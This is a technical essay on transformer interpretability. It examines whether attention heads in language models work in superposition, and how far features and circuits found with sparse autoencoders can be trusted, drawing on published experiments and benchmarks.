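If each SAE feature represents a single meaning, and many features are spread over several heads, then many units of meaning are spread over several heads. There is little doubt that many features are spread this way. Kissane and colleagues' feature for questions beginning with "Which", for example, drew on three heads. But it is an assumption that each feature represents a single meaning, and He and colleagues present it as one when they say that spread features are evidence for attention superposition if SAE features represent single meanings.

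They also observe that successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", handle acronyms, copying and greater-than comparisons as well, and that most heads in GPT-2 have no clear interpretation. Both observations suggest that individual heads have several roles, but neither suggests that a role requires more than one head.

### Heads are not like neurons

The hypothesis comes from an analogy with neurons, where having several roles does imply superposition. An MLP neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream. If it responds to both academic citations and Korean text, its output doesn't show which of the two is present, so later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish them.

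Luger and colleagues point out that a single head can write in many directions. A head in GPT-2 Small has 64 output dimensions, so it can write the output for one behaviour in one direction and the output for an unrelated behaviour in another. Later layers can then tell the two apart without help from any other head. A head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition.

This also weakens the idea that models must spread units because they have few heads. The 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 Small together have 768 output dimensions, so the layer can hold far more than 12 units before their outputs have to overlap. Attention patterns are more limited, because each head has only one at each position. Two units in the same head have to share that pattern even if they need to attend to different tokens, which is a better reason to spread them over heads.

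Luger and colleagues suspect that some units do span several heads, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

### Five units in two heads

Toy models show that attention superposition is at least possible. Anthropic's notes from January 2024 describe a small experiment with five units and only two heads. Each unit had a random attention pattern and a random OV circuit, both sparse (mostly zeros). The model had to mix the five units into two heads to approximate the output of five separate heads after negative values were set to zero.

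Anthropic's model learned two numbers for each unit, one per head, and used them to mix both the attention patterns and the OV circuits. If $m_f$ is the pair of numbers for unit $f$, multiplying out the two heads gives

$$\sum_{f}\sum_{g}\,(m_f \cdot m_g)\; A_f\, X\, W_g$$

where $X$ is the residual stream, $A_f$ is the attention pattern of unit $f$ and $W_g$ is the OV circuit of unit $g$. The target contains only the terms with $f = g$, each with a weight of 1. The other terms are errors, in which information moves along one unit's attention pattern but through another unit's OV circuit. To remove all of them, the five pairs would have to be at right angles to each other, which is impossible in two dimensions. If they had length one and were evenly spaced around a circle, for instance, each would overlap by 0.31 with its two neighbours and by −0.81 with the other two.

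When the OV circuits were sparse, the trained model arranged the five units in a pattern much like those of neurons in superposition. It generally didn't do this when the circuits were dense. Judging by the formula, this is because a sparse OV circuit affects only a few coordinates, so the unwanted terms do less damage.

The experiment doesn't show whether language models do this. The researchers chose five units and two heads in advance, and gave the model finished attention patterns to mix. The model's mixing weights could also be negative, while a real head's attention weights are always positive and add up to one.

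### A replacement layer with thousands of heads

He and colleagues looked for attention units in real models. Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), trains a much wider attention layer to imitate an existing one. Each Lorsa head reads a single direction at the tokens it attends to and writes a single direction:

$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\,(w_v^h \cdot x_j), \qquad \hat{a}_i = \sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h$$

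The activation $z_i^h$ is now one number instead of a vector. At each position, only the $K$ heads with the largest activations contribute to the output $\hat{a}_i$. Training minimises the squared difference between this output and the original layer's. He and colleagues used 800 million tokens for each of two models, with the following settings per layer:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
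| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate query and key circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |

Groups of 64 Lorsa heads in Pythia, or 128 in Llama, share one query and key circuit and so have the same attention pattern. Each group resembles an ordinary head with only a few output dimensions active at a time. Ideally, every Lorsa head would have its own simple circuit, but performance dropped sharply when these circuits had fewer dimensions than the original heads, and full-size circuits for thousands of heads would take too much compute.

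The resulting Lorsa heads are about as easy to interpret as SAE features. A language model wrote explanations for a sample of both, then predicted activations or attention from those explanations. Lorsa scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the rest. On the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads in Llama fetch the first number. One is active if that number is between 27 and 43, another if it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and the third if it ends in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 activates all three. The heads combine additively in the sense of *Summing Up the Facts*, with each contributing a readable clue that doesn't determine the number by itself.

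### Where the 25 per cent comes from

He and colleagues report that about 25 per cent of the learned units, called Lorsa heads, are spread across several original heads. To measure this in Pythia-160M, they estimated how much each original head contributes to each Lorsa head, averaged over more than a million tokens. For each Lorsa head, they then found the smallest number of original heads that together contribute more than 90 per cent.

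| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| One | about 1/2 |
| Two | about 1/4 |
| Three | about 1/8 |
| More than three | about 1/8 |

By this measure, about half of the units are spread over several heads, not a quarter. About a quarter need exactly two heads and another quarter need three or more. The figure of 25 per cent could refer to either group, and the 2025 version of the paper does not say which.

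The threshold is strict, so a unit that gets 88 per cent of its output from one head and 7 per cent from another counts as spread over two heads, just like a unit that gets 50 per cent from one and 45 per cent from the other. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the first unit would count as belonging to one head.

Averaging over tokens can also make heads appear to cooperate when they never do. Suppose a unit comes entirely from head A in half of all texts and entirely from head B in the other half. Each head contributes 50 per cent on average, so the unit counts as spread over both.

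The paper's main example doesn't look like a shared unit either. It is a Lorsa head that predicts "you" when "you" followed the current word earlier in the text, and it comes in almost equal parts from heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia-160M. But each of these is an induction head, and a researcher could work out what either one does without looking at the other.

### How two ordinary heads can produce one spread feature

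The case for attention superposition has a gap that its supporters do not address, but that follows from the way SAEs are trained. Suppose two heads in the same layer both write "basketball" on the same tokens, head A with strength $a$ and head B with strength $b$. An SAE on their joined outputs could learn a separate feature for each head. This reconstructs both outputs exactly and costs $2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for each active feature. It could also learn one feature that covers both heads in equal proportions. The best reconstruction with that feature leaves an error of $(a-b)^2/2$, so the single feature is cheaper on that token whenever

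$$\frac{(a-b)^2}{2} < \lambda$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and strengths of 1 and 0.8, the error is only 0.02, so using one feature gives a lower loss. With strengths of 1 and 0.4, the error is 0.18, and using two features gives a lower loss. SAEs that penalise the sum of the activations are similarly biased towards using one feature, because one feature with an activation of 1.41 can replace two with an activation of 1 each.

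The SAE will tend to merge the two heads into one feature if they are usually active together and in similar proportions, regardless of what they write. Both might write "basketball", one might write "basketball" and the other "Chicago", or the two might be halves of a shared unit. In every case, the decoder weights spread over both heads. So spread weights can't distinguish addition from a shared unit, and the first premise of the argument fails wherever an SAE has merged two independent units.

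Extraction heads are likely to meet the condition. In layer 22 of Pythia-2.8B, both the subject head L22H17 and the mixed head L22H15 write "basketball" on the Jordan prompt. Direct logit attribution shows this for each head separately, so their contributions add up. An SAE trained on that layer might learn one "basketball" feature that spans both heads. Prompts that ask for an athlete's country could separate them, because L22H17 writes the sport anyway, while L22H15 depends partly on the question. But if such prompts are rare in the training text, the SAE would gain little from learning a separate feature for each head.

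In Gemma 2 2B, L18H5 and L20H3 are in different layers, so an SAE for one layer can't merge their contributions into a single feature. An SAE that covers both layers could, because the two heads' contributions tend to rise and fall together.

Lorsa has even less information than an attention-output SAE, because it learns to predict only the sum of the heads' outputs. Two heads that both write $b$ produce the sum $2b$, and so do two heads that write $b + n$ and $b - n$. The training target is the same in both cases, so a Lorsa head that writes $b$ fits them equally well.

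If two heads that always write the same thing together count as one unit, as a supporter could argue, then attention superposition is no longer a reason to distrust the study of single heads. He et al. worry that one head's attention pattern does not explain the whole mechanism and can be misleading. But when two heads each write "basketball", each head's pattern correctly explains its own contribution.

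### A test on the features themselves

An SAE trained on the separate $z$ vectors does keep some of the information we need, since $W_O^h d_k^h$ is what head $h$ would write for feature $k$. We can compare the length of the sum of these vectors with the sum of their lengths:

$$r_k = \frac{\big\|\sum_h W_O^h d_k^h\big\|}{\sum_h \big\|W_O^h d_k^h\big\|}$$

The ratio is 1 if all the heads write in the same direction and falls as they cancel each other out. Here are some examples with two heads, assuming that the directions for different words have length one and are at right angles:

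| First head writes | Second head writes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| basketball | basketball | 1.00 |
| basketball | Chicago | 0.71 |
| 3 × basketball | −1 × basketball | 0.50 |
| basketball + 2 × football − 2 × tennis | basketball − 2 × football + 2 × tennis | 0.33 |

The last row is the shared unit from the earlier example. A low ratio isn't proof of a shared unit, because the ratio is also low in the third row, where one head promotes the answer, the other suppresses it, and both are readable. But a ratio close to 1 would rule out strong cancellation. Researchers could calculate the ratio for every feature in the published SAEs without running the language model, then examine the features with the lowest values.

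### Multi-token transcoders

Anthropic researchers tested the hypothesis more directly. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained multi-token transcoders, which extend ordinary transcoders to information that moves between tokens. A feature $k$ has an activation $f_k(x_j)$ at each source token. The transcoder moves it to later positions with a fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns and then writes one direction $d_k$:

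$$\hat{a}_i = \sum_k d_k \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\sum_h c_k^h A_{ij}^h\Big) f_k(x_j)$$

The weight $c_k^h$ sets how much of head $h$'s attention pattern the feature uses. (The full version adds a term that lets a feature stay at its own token.) The toy model mixes attention patterns in the same way.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model and compared them with a version in which each feature could use only one head. For the same reconstruction error, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse, and many more of them attended between seemingly unrelated tokens. The researchers call this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition in their detailed discussion, and describe the overall evidence as significant in their summary.

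The number of features could differ because the outputs of attention heads add together. If three heads write "basketball" on the same tokens, the unrestricted transcoder can use one feature that mixes their attention patterns, while the single-head version needs three features to reproduce all of their contributions. Two to four heads active together per feature would produce a gap of about the reported size.

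The worse attention patterns are stronger evidence, but they could also have another explanation. A polysemantic head attends to some tokens for reasons unrelated to the feature, and a single-head feature inherits that attention. Adding a second head that shares only the relevant role would dilute the unrelated attention. The combined pattern would then look cleaner than either head's, but it may be a product of the transcoder rather than something the model computes.

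Jermyn and colleagues also found signs of features that span layers. They trained SAEs on the heads' value vectors in layers 4 and 10, which contain the model's clearest induction heads. An SAE covering both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with a similar error. We would expect this if each feature in the joint SAE replaced one from each layer. But two induction heads that do the same job in different layers could produce this result without being parts of one unit.

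### Operations that need more than one direction

Attention-output SAEs work on the outputs of the original attention patterns, multi-token transcoders mix those patterns, and Lorsa learns new ones. But as Luger and colleagues note, all three give each feature a single output direction.

This suits an operation that always writes the same thing. It is less suitable for copying, in which the output depends on what the head finds. Consider a head that turns any of four sports at an athlete's name into the matching word:

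$$W_O W_V = \sum_{s=1}^{4} w_s\, p_s^\top$$

Here $p_s$ is the direction for sport $s$ at the name, and $w_s$ is the direction that promotes the corresponding word. If the four directions on each side are independent, this matrix has rank 4, so it can't be written with fewer than four pairs of input and output directions. A method with one output direction per feature has to split it into four features, one per sport, although "copy the sport" is a single rule. The heads that Anthropic found in its athlete study, which turn basketball, baseball and tennis features into matching words, probably work this way.

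Splitting also affects the count of spread units. If two heads in a layer both copy sports on the same prompts, each of the four features may draw on both heads, and one overlap then counts as four spread units. For an induction head that copies thousands of different words, the overcount could be far greater. The share of Lorsa heads that are spread is therefore measured over pieces of operations, and the share of complete operations that are spread could be quite different.

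Jermyn and colleagues found patterns consistent with this kind of splitting. Several features often had nearly identical weights on the heads, so they moved different information along the same attention pattern. Induction features formed clear groups, as did features for a token's place in a clause. The group sizes followed a smooth curve, so there seems to be no natural number of directions per unit. The researchers had expected small groups for simple associations and large ones for copying.

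Luger and colleagues suggest that the answer selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku may be a single operation of high rank. They don't know how many dimensions such operations usually need. Two to six might be manageable, but an operation that needs nearly all of a head's dimensions would be hard to describe even after a method had isolated it.

Attention patterns have the same problem. Lorsa needed full-size query and key circuits to perform well. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from rank-one query and key features, but could not find a set that was both accurate and small. In nearly every version they tried, about a thousand induction features accounted for almost all of the reconstruction.

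### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* starts from the model's weights, so it offers evidence that doesn't depend on SAE features. In that paper, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each part reads one direction $V_c$ and writes one direction $U_c$. Training favours a set of parts in which only a few are necessary on any given token. The model also has to keep working when any combination of the unnecessary parts is removed, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. This requirement is meant to prevent parts that together match the model's output only because their errors cancel.

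Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and six heads per layer. The method produced about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each position. The query matrix joins the weights of all six heads, so one part can affect several of them. In the second attention layer, no query or key part was confined to one head. They treat this as only weak evidence that computations span heads, and examine specific behaviours to find out more.

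One query part and one key part, both active on nearly every token, make heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all of the layer's heads that normally attend to them, while removing other query parts had no visible effect. The heads seem to read largely different information from those tokens, which may let the layer pass on more information than one head could.

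This is good causal evidence that a single component of the weights controls several heads. It is weaker evidence for a shared unit, because we can see each head's attention to recent tokens by looking at that head alone. One head is a typical previous-token head, and several others attend to the previous token less strongly. If several heads' queries depend on the same direction in the residual stream, one component can control them all. As with a merged SAE feature, that doesn't mean the heads depend on each other.

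Two other cases show how much the spread can vary. The same query part also interacts with a key part for punctuation and line breaks. Most of the layer's heads respond to this pair, but some attend only a few tokens back while another attends much further. A query part for verbs such as "is" and "seems", which helps detect phrases like "it is", instead has most of its weight in one head and a smaller share in a second.

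Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish distributed computation from attention superposition. They use the second term only when a layer's computations outnumber the heads they are spread over. If two heads jointly perform one computation, it is distributed but not in superposition.

The decomposition is also far from exact. The original model has a prediction loss of 2.71, compared with 2.84 when the unnecessary parts are scaled down at random. The original model had already reached 2.84 after about 27 per cent of its training. The team has not tested whether parts of extraction heads in a larger model behave the same way.

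### Can a model manage with fewer heads?

If models need to spread their work over many heads, making them use fewer should hurt performance. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* provides some evidence on this. Its method adds a gate to every connection between two tokens in every head, then continues training with a penalty on open gates. A limit on the model's prediction loss keeps the penalty from damaging performance.

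| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections still in use | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their target loss. To count the heads a task required, the researchers ranked the heads by their individual effects and kept the top ones until they accounted for 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer. On a task that involves copying a string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed nine.

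The difference is smaller but still clear for the connections between individual features. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* reports that, in ten attribution graphs for GPT-2, the original model needed 3.4 times as many heads as the sparse model to account for 90 per cent of the effect of one feature on another. For the prompt about the opposite of "large", the sparse model needed five heads and the original more than 40.

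A model with GPT-2's architecture can perform about as well while using far fewer heads for each task. Much of the spread in the original model is evidently unnecessary, which suggests overlapping or redundant contributions more than units that exist only across several heads. But the extra training changes the weights and may have gathered shared units into single heads, in which case the sparse model would show little trace of them. The result therefore doesn't show how the original model divided its work.

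### What would settle the question

One clear example would be enough to show that shared units exist. Luger and colleagues would accept a behaviour that is difficult to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when a few heads are viewed together. The heads that help Claude 3.5 Haiku decide where to break a line don't qualify because each one makes sense by itself, even though together they perform a complex calculation.

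For factual recall, Gemma 2 2B would be a practical model to search, since it has attention-output SAEs for every layer. A researcher could collect the features at the last position that promote the right answer and receive contributions from at least two heads, then select those with a low ratio $r_k$. They could then try to interpret what each head writes on a wide range of texts, not only on prompts about athletes. If every head's part is interpretable, the feature is a sum of ordinary contributions.

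The researcher could then test this causally by keeping head A's output from the Jordan prompt and replacing head B's with its average output. If both heads simply write "basketball", the model should become less confident in "basketball". If they form a shared unit, the model should shift towards a specific wrong answer, such as "football", and towards a different one if the researcher replaces A's output instead. To rule out self-repair, the researcher would measure the direct effect on the logits with later layers held fixed.

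Luger and colleagues propose another experiment to show when a head works independently of others. It would replace one polysemantic head with several new ones, each responsible for a single behaviour, and check whether together they reproduce the original head's output. If each new head makes sense on its own, the original had several roles, none of which depended on other heads.

It is harder to show that shared units are absent. Luger and colleagues describe a case that most searches would miss, in which a unit exists only in the weak activations of many heads, each of which appears to do something else when strongly active. Researchers have found a feature for Hebrew text hidden among neurons in this way. To find a similar unit in attention heads, they would have to sample weak activations as well as the strongest ones.

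## How far feature circuits can be trusted

A search for shared units that starts from SAE features can only find what the SAE has captured, and any claim that heads add evidence or pass information to one another has the same limit. If the SAE leaves an athlete's sport out of its reconstruction, or divides the information differently from the model, the features can misrepresent which heads take part.

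### When the error term carries the fact

An SAE can lose a fact completely, and so be useless for studying it, without any visible change in its quality scores. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on knowing an athlete's sport, and the SAE's reconstruction raises the model's loss on those tokens from 0.4 to 5. The average loss then rises by only 0.00046. If zeroing the activation raises the average loss by 8, loss recovered falls by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

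Comparing an SAE with zero ablation also makes it look better than it is. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calculates loss recovered for a set of SAEs on the layer 8 residual stream of GPT-2 Small, relative both to zeroing the activation and to replacing the activation with its average.

| Features in the SAE | Compared with zeroing | Compared with the average |
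|---|---|---|
| 768 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 12,288 | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| 98,304 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

The smallest SAE increases loss by 8.5 per cent as much as zeroing the activations does, and by 12.4 per cent as much as replacing them with their average does. The average is the fairer comparison because it keeps whatever all texts have in common. However, the comparison is still made on ordinary text, in which any one fact is rare.

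Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, measured directly how often SAE reconstructions lose facts. For 40 cities whose country and continent the model knew, they replaced the residual stream at the city's name with an SAE's reconstruction and counted how often the model still answered correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each of their two sets of prompts.

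| SAE | After layer 1 | After layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 95 and 95 | 88 and 90 |
| Bloom | 56 and 47 | 77 and 86 |
| Apollo, trained to preserve the model's predictions | 67 and 35 | 83 and 61 |
| Apollo, trained to preserve later layers as well | 1 and 0 | 84 and 76 |

Reconstruction error predicted these results poorly. After layer 5, the second Apollo SAE had about 2.5 times the squared error of the Bloom SAE but kept a similar share of the facts.

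Feature circuits are probably least reliable for rare facts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others, with about 20 active at a time. Four types of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. All four recovered mostly common features. The test was demanding because the features shared only 100 dimensions. Still, a feature for one little-known athlete would also be rare, so an SAE might miss it too.

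The missing information can change which heads seem to matter. An attention-output SAE works on the joined $z$ vectors, so its error also has one section per head, $\varepsilon^h$. The direct contribution of head $h$ to "basketball" is

$$w \cdot W_O^h z^h = \sum_k f_k\; w \cdot W_O^h d_k^h + w \cdot W_O^h b_{\text{dec}}^h + w \cdot W_O^h \varepsilon^h$$

where $w$ is the word's row in the unembedding matrix. Here are two invented heads, with the constant left out:

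| | From features | From the error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head P | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Head Q | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The two heads contribute almost equally, but someone who looks only at features would conclude that nearly all of the contribution comes from P. Calculating the error's share for each head takes little compute, and researchers who publish head attributions or DFA could report it alongside them.

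*Sparse Feature Circuits* handles the problem by making each error term a separate node in the circuit. The circuit then accounts for everything the model does, but some of its nodes have no label. In an early version of the work, on the small model Pythia-70M, the errors made up 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations. The researchers also noticed that errors accounted for less of the effect in circuits built from better SAEs.

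Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested whether the error is enough to support a behaviour by itself. They removed the reconstruction and kept the error:

$$a \leftarrow \mathbb{E}[a] + (a - \hat{a})$$

If the error contains nothing relevant, the model should do as badly with the average activation plus the error as with the average alone. Suppose the right answer leads by 3.3 logits in the intact model, by 0.3 with the average activation, and by 1.8 with the average plus the error. The error then preserves half of the behaviour.

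Makelov and colleagues tested SAEs on the task in which GPT-2 Small chooses between two names, by intervening on groups of heads with the same role. SAEs trained on sentences from the task did well, but those trained on general text did not, and the model also did the task less well with their reconstructions. Nearly all published SAEs are trained on general text, so the test is worth repeating on factual prompts before interpreting the features.

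### Features that change with the dictionary

An SAE may capture a fact in a feature other than the one whose label matches it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied features for the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B. One layer 3 feature seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model could identify that word's first letter. A feature for the word "short" was active instead.

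The researchers then traced where the information had gone. The direction of the "short" feature had a small component along "starts with S", about a fifth as large as the main feature's. But the "short" feature was about five times as active on this word, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but had no significant effect if they first removed its "starts with S" component. They call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

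The sparsity penalty causes absorption and also favours merging the outputs of two heads into one feature. If every word that activates "short" also starts with S, one feature that points in the combined direction reconstructs the activation as well as two separate features and incurs a smaller penalty. In a toy model with four features, the SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one of them could occur only together with another. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not remove it.

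Facts about people have the same hierarchy. The Michael Jordan known for basketball is always a basketball player, so a dictionary with a feature for him could include the basketball direction in that feature and leave the general basketball feature inactive. A researcher looking for the heads that read "basketball" at his name would then not find the general feature active there. The risk is greatest for famous athletes, who are the most likely to have their own feature and to appear in a researcher's examples.

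In feature splitting, by contrast, a larger dictionary divides one feature into several recognisable ones. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B has one feature for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a small l. Splitting is usually easier to notice, because each new feature still has a sensible label.

Leask and colleagues studied how dictionaries change with size by moving features between SAEs. They called a feature of the larger SAE novel if its cosine similarity to every feature of the smaller one was below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2). Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 were novel relative to an SAE with 768. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's squared error was noticeably higher on texts where that feature was active. Adding novel features to the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had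 missed some information rather than just describing it more coarsely.

Larger dictionaries don't converge on indivisible features either. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-feature SAE to test whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with E. A language model given such a list of parts picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. But the second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so these lists are incomplete.

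For the study of heads, this means that the number of features that seem to be spread over several heads depends on the size of the dictionary. Suppose head P writes "basketball" for every basketball player, and head Q in the same layer does so only for 50 famous ones. Three dictionaries might describe these heads as follows:

| Dictionary | Features for basketball players | Features that span both heads |
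|---|---|---|
| Small | One for all players | 1 of 1 |
| Medium | One for famous players, one for the rest | 1 of 2 |
| Large | One for each famous player, one for the rest | 50 of 51 |

The heads behave identically in all three cases. A statement such as "half of the features are spread over several heads" therefore describes the dictionary as well as the model, and the figure may change with another dictionary.

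A head's contribution along a direction chosen in advance, such as $w \cdot W_O^h z^h$ for the word "basketball", avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the SAE divides the rest. Researchers can use features to find a promising direction and then measure each head's contribution along it. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

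Newer training methods reduce absorption and splitting. *C²R* (2026) adds a term to the training objective that lowers both compared with BatchTopK, a standard design. Matryoshka SAEs, which arrange features in nested dictionaries, reduce both further but reconstruct the activations less well.

### Do the features match known facts?

If a model stores a city's country and continent in separate parts of its activations, a good sparse autoencoder should let us change one without changing the other. Chaudhary and Geiger tested this in GPT-2 Small with data from RAVEL, a benchmark for separating related facts. They took the residual stream at one city's name, such as Toronto, and set some of its features to their values for another city, such as Tokyo. Changing only the country features should make the model place Toronto in Japan but still in North America. Changing only the continent features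 should make it place Toronto in Asia but still in Canada.

The researchers did not choose features by their labels. They trained a mask $m$ with one entry per feature, which ended up close to 0 (keep the first city's value) or 1 (use the second's):

$$f = (1 - m) \odot f_{\text{first}} + m \odot f_{\text{second}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each entry of the mask multiplies the matching feature. The 40 cities give 1,600 ordered pairs for each target, with 70 per cent used for training, 10 per cent for validation and 20 per cent for the final test.

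For comparison, the team trained the same kind of mask on the individual coordinates of the residual stream, which they call neurons. They also used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the vector so that some of the new coordinates hold the country and others the continent. DAS has an advantage because it learns from the same task it is tested on. The score is the average of the country and continent accuracies.

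| Features | Changing the country, layer 1 | Changing the country, layer 5 | Changing the continent, layer 1 | Changing the continent, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 94 | 96 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 73 | 72 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 70 | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 64 | 45 | 62 |
| Apollo SAEs | 54 and 59 | 44 and 44 | 52 and 57 | 40 and 39 |

The separate accuracies suggest that even a score in the low seventies shows little separation between country and continent. If half of the city pairs share a continent, swapping the entire vector would always change the country correctly and would keep the right continent half of the time, for a score of 75. When targeting the country at layer 1, the neuron mask swapped 89 per cent of the coordinates, with accuracies of 96 for the country and 46 for the continent. The OpenAI SAE had similar accuracies of 95 and 51, so both results are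 close to what a complete swap would give.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) shows that the residual stream holds the two facts in separable directions, so the failure comes from the SAE dictionaries. But the test covers one small model, 40 cities with single-token names, and SAEs from 2024 or earlier. It also covers the residual stream, not the output of attention heads.

*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE evaluations, later applied RAVEL on a larger scale, testing the country, continent and language of cities, and the birth country, field and gender of Nobel laureates. It uses the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate. It leaves out the error term because including it often lowered the score by about 0.02. This may be because the error still contains information about the original city, which works against the edit.

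*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features scored 0.706 out of 1 on this benchmark. This score can't be compared with the best SAE result in GPT-2, though the numbers look similar, because the models, facts and methods of selecting features differ. We also can't tell from the score whether the SAE does better than neurons or comes close to DAS.

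Newer SAE designs have not clearly improved on this. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports that its design leaves unrelated facts intact more often than the alternatives, scoring 0.65 on that part of the test. *C²R* reduced feature absorption and splitting but performed only about as well as the standard design it modifies.

A more serious doubt concerns the benchmark itself. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with some components kept random or close to random. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. In a third, the encoder stayed random. These SAEs scored 0.73 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. Their features were also nearly as easy for a language model to explain, scoring 0.87 against 0.90.

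The result means that a good RAVEL score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own variables. With more than 70,000 directions to choose from, a selection procedure may find a useful combination even if the directions are partly random. But the result doesn't prove that trained features are random. When a direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, 36 per cent of its squared length can still be learned, and the frozen versions still learn the parameters that aren't frozen.

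*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also argues that SAEs can behave alike without containing the same features. In one comparison on Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on a hundredth of the usual data scored 0.657 on RAVEL, and one trained on the full amount scored 0.641. Both had well over 1,000 active features per vector, far more than the SAEs used for circuits, so the result may not hold for sparser SAEs.

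Chanin measured the overall RAVEL score five times on the same SAE and found that a difference of only 0.004 between two single runs would be reliable, so random noise in the benchmark is not the explanation. The score could also weakly distinguish slightly different versions of the Matryoshka design. Nobody can check whether a higher score means better features, because that would require a language model whose true features we know.

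Makelov and colleagues used a stricter test, which did distinguish learned features from random ones. For the task with two names, they first built a dictionary from the known variables: the repeated name, the other name (which is the answer), and which of them comes first. The vector for the answer "Mary" is simply the average activation on prompts where the answer is "Mary", minus the average over all prompts:

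$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{answer is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

To change the answer from "John" to "Mary", they subtracted $u_{\text{John}}$ and added $u_{\text{Mary}}$. For an SAE, the equivalent edit removes one active feature and adds another. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same word as it does with activations from a real prompt about Mary.

They also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed. This matters because an SAE with one feature for every combination of names could reach high accuracy by replacing all three variables at once, without separating them.

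Ordinary SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary. Two newer designs, gated and top-k SAEs, were competitive with it, especially when the researchers could choose the best features for each edit regardless of their labels. An ordinary SAE with a frozen random decoder did far worse. The test is probably harder to pass by combining many unrelated directions because it allows only two changes.

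These better results come from SAEs trained only on sentences from the task. Among ordinary SAEs, those trained on general text did even worse than those trained on the task. Makelov and colleagues also point out that they chose the variables themselves, based on earlier work on this circuit, and for most tasks nobody knows which variables the model uses.

The supervised method would be useful for extraction heads because the relevant variable, here the athlete's sport, is easy to guess. For each head, a researcher could average the output at "of" over many basketball players and subtract the average over all athletes. If adding this vector to the head's output on a prompt about a baseball player changes the model's answer, the head can carry information about the sport. This test needs no SAE, and comparing two heads' vectors for the same sport would show whether they write similar information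 about it.

### How much of the behaviour a circuit explains

A circuit of real features can still leave out much of what the model does. *Sparse Feature Circuits* measures this with two scores, based on a metric $m$ such as the lead of the right word over a wrong one. For a circuit $C$, the researchers run the model with every node outside $C$ set to its average value. Faithfulness is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

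where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with every node set to its average. If the lead is 4 in the full model, 0 with the empty circuit and 3 with the proposed one, faithfulness is 0.75.

Completeness is the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, $F(M \setminus C)$. The ideal value is zero, because the rest of the model should not be able to do the task. If removing the circuit still leaves a lead of 2, the score is 0.5, and the circuit leaves out components that can produce the behaviour without it.

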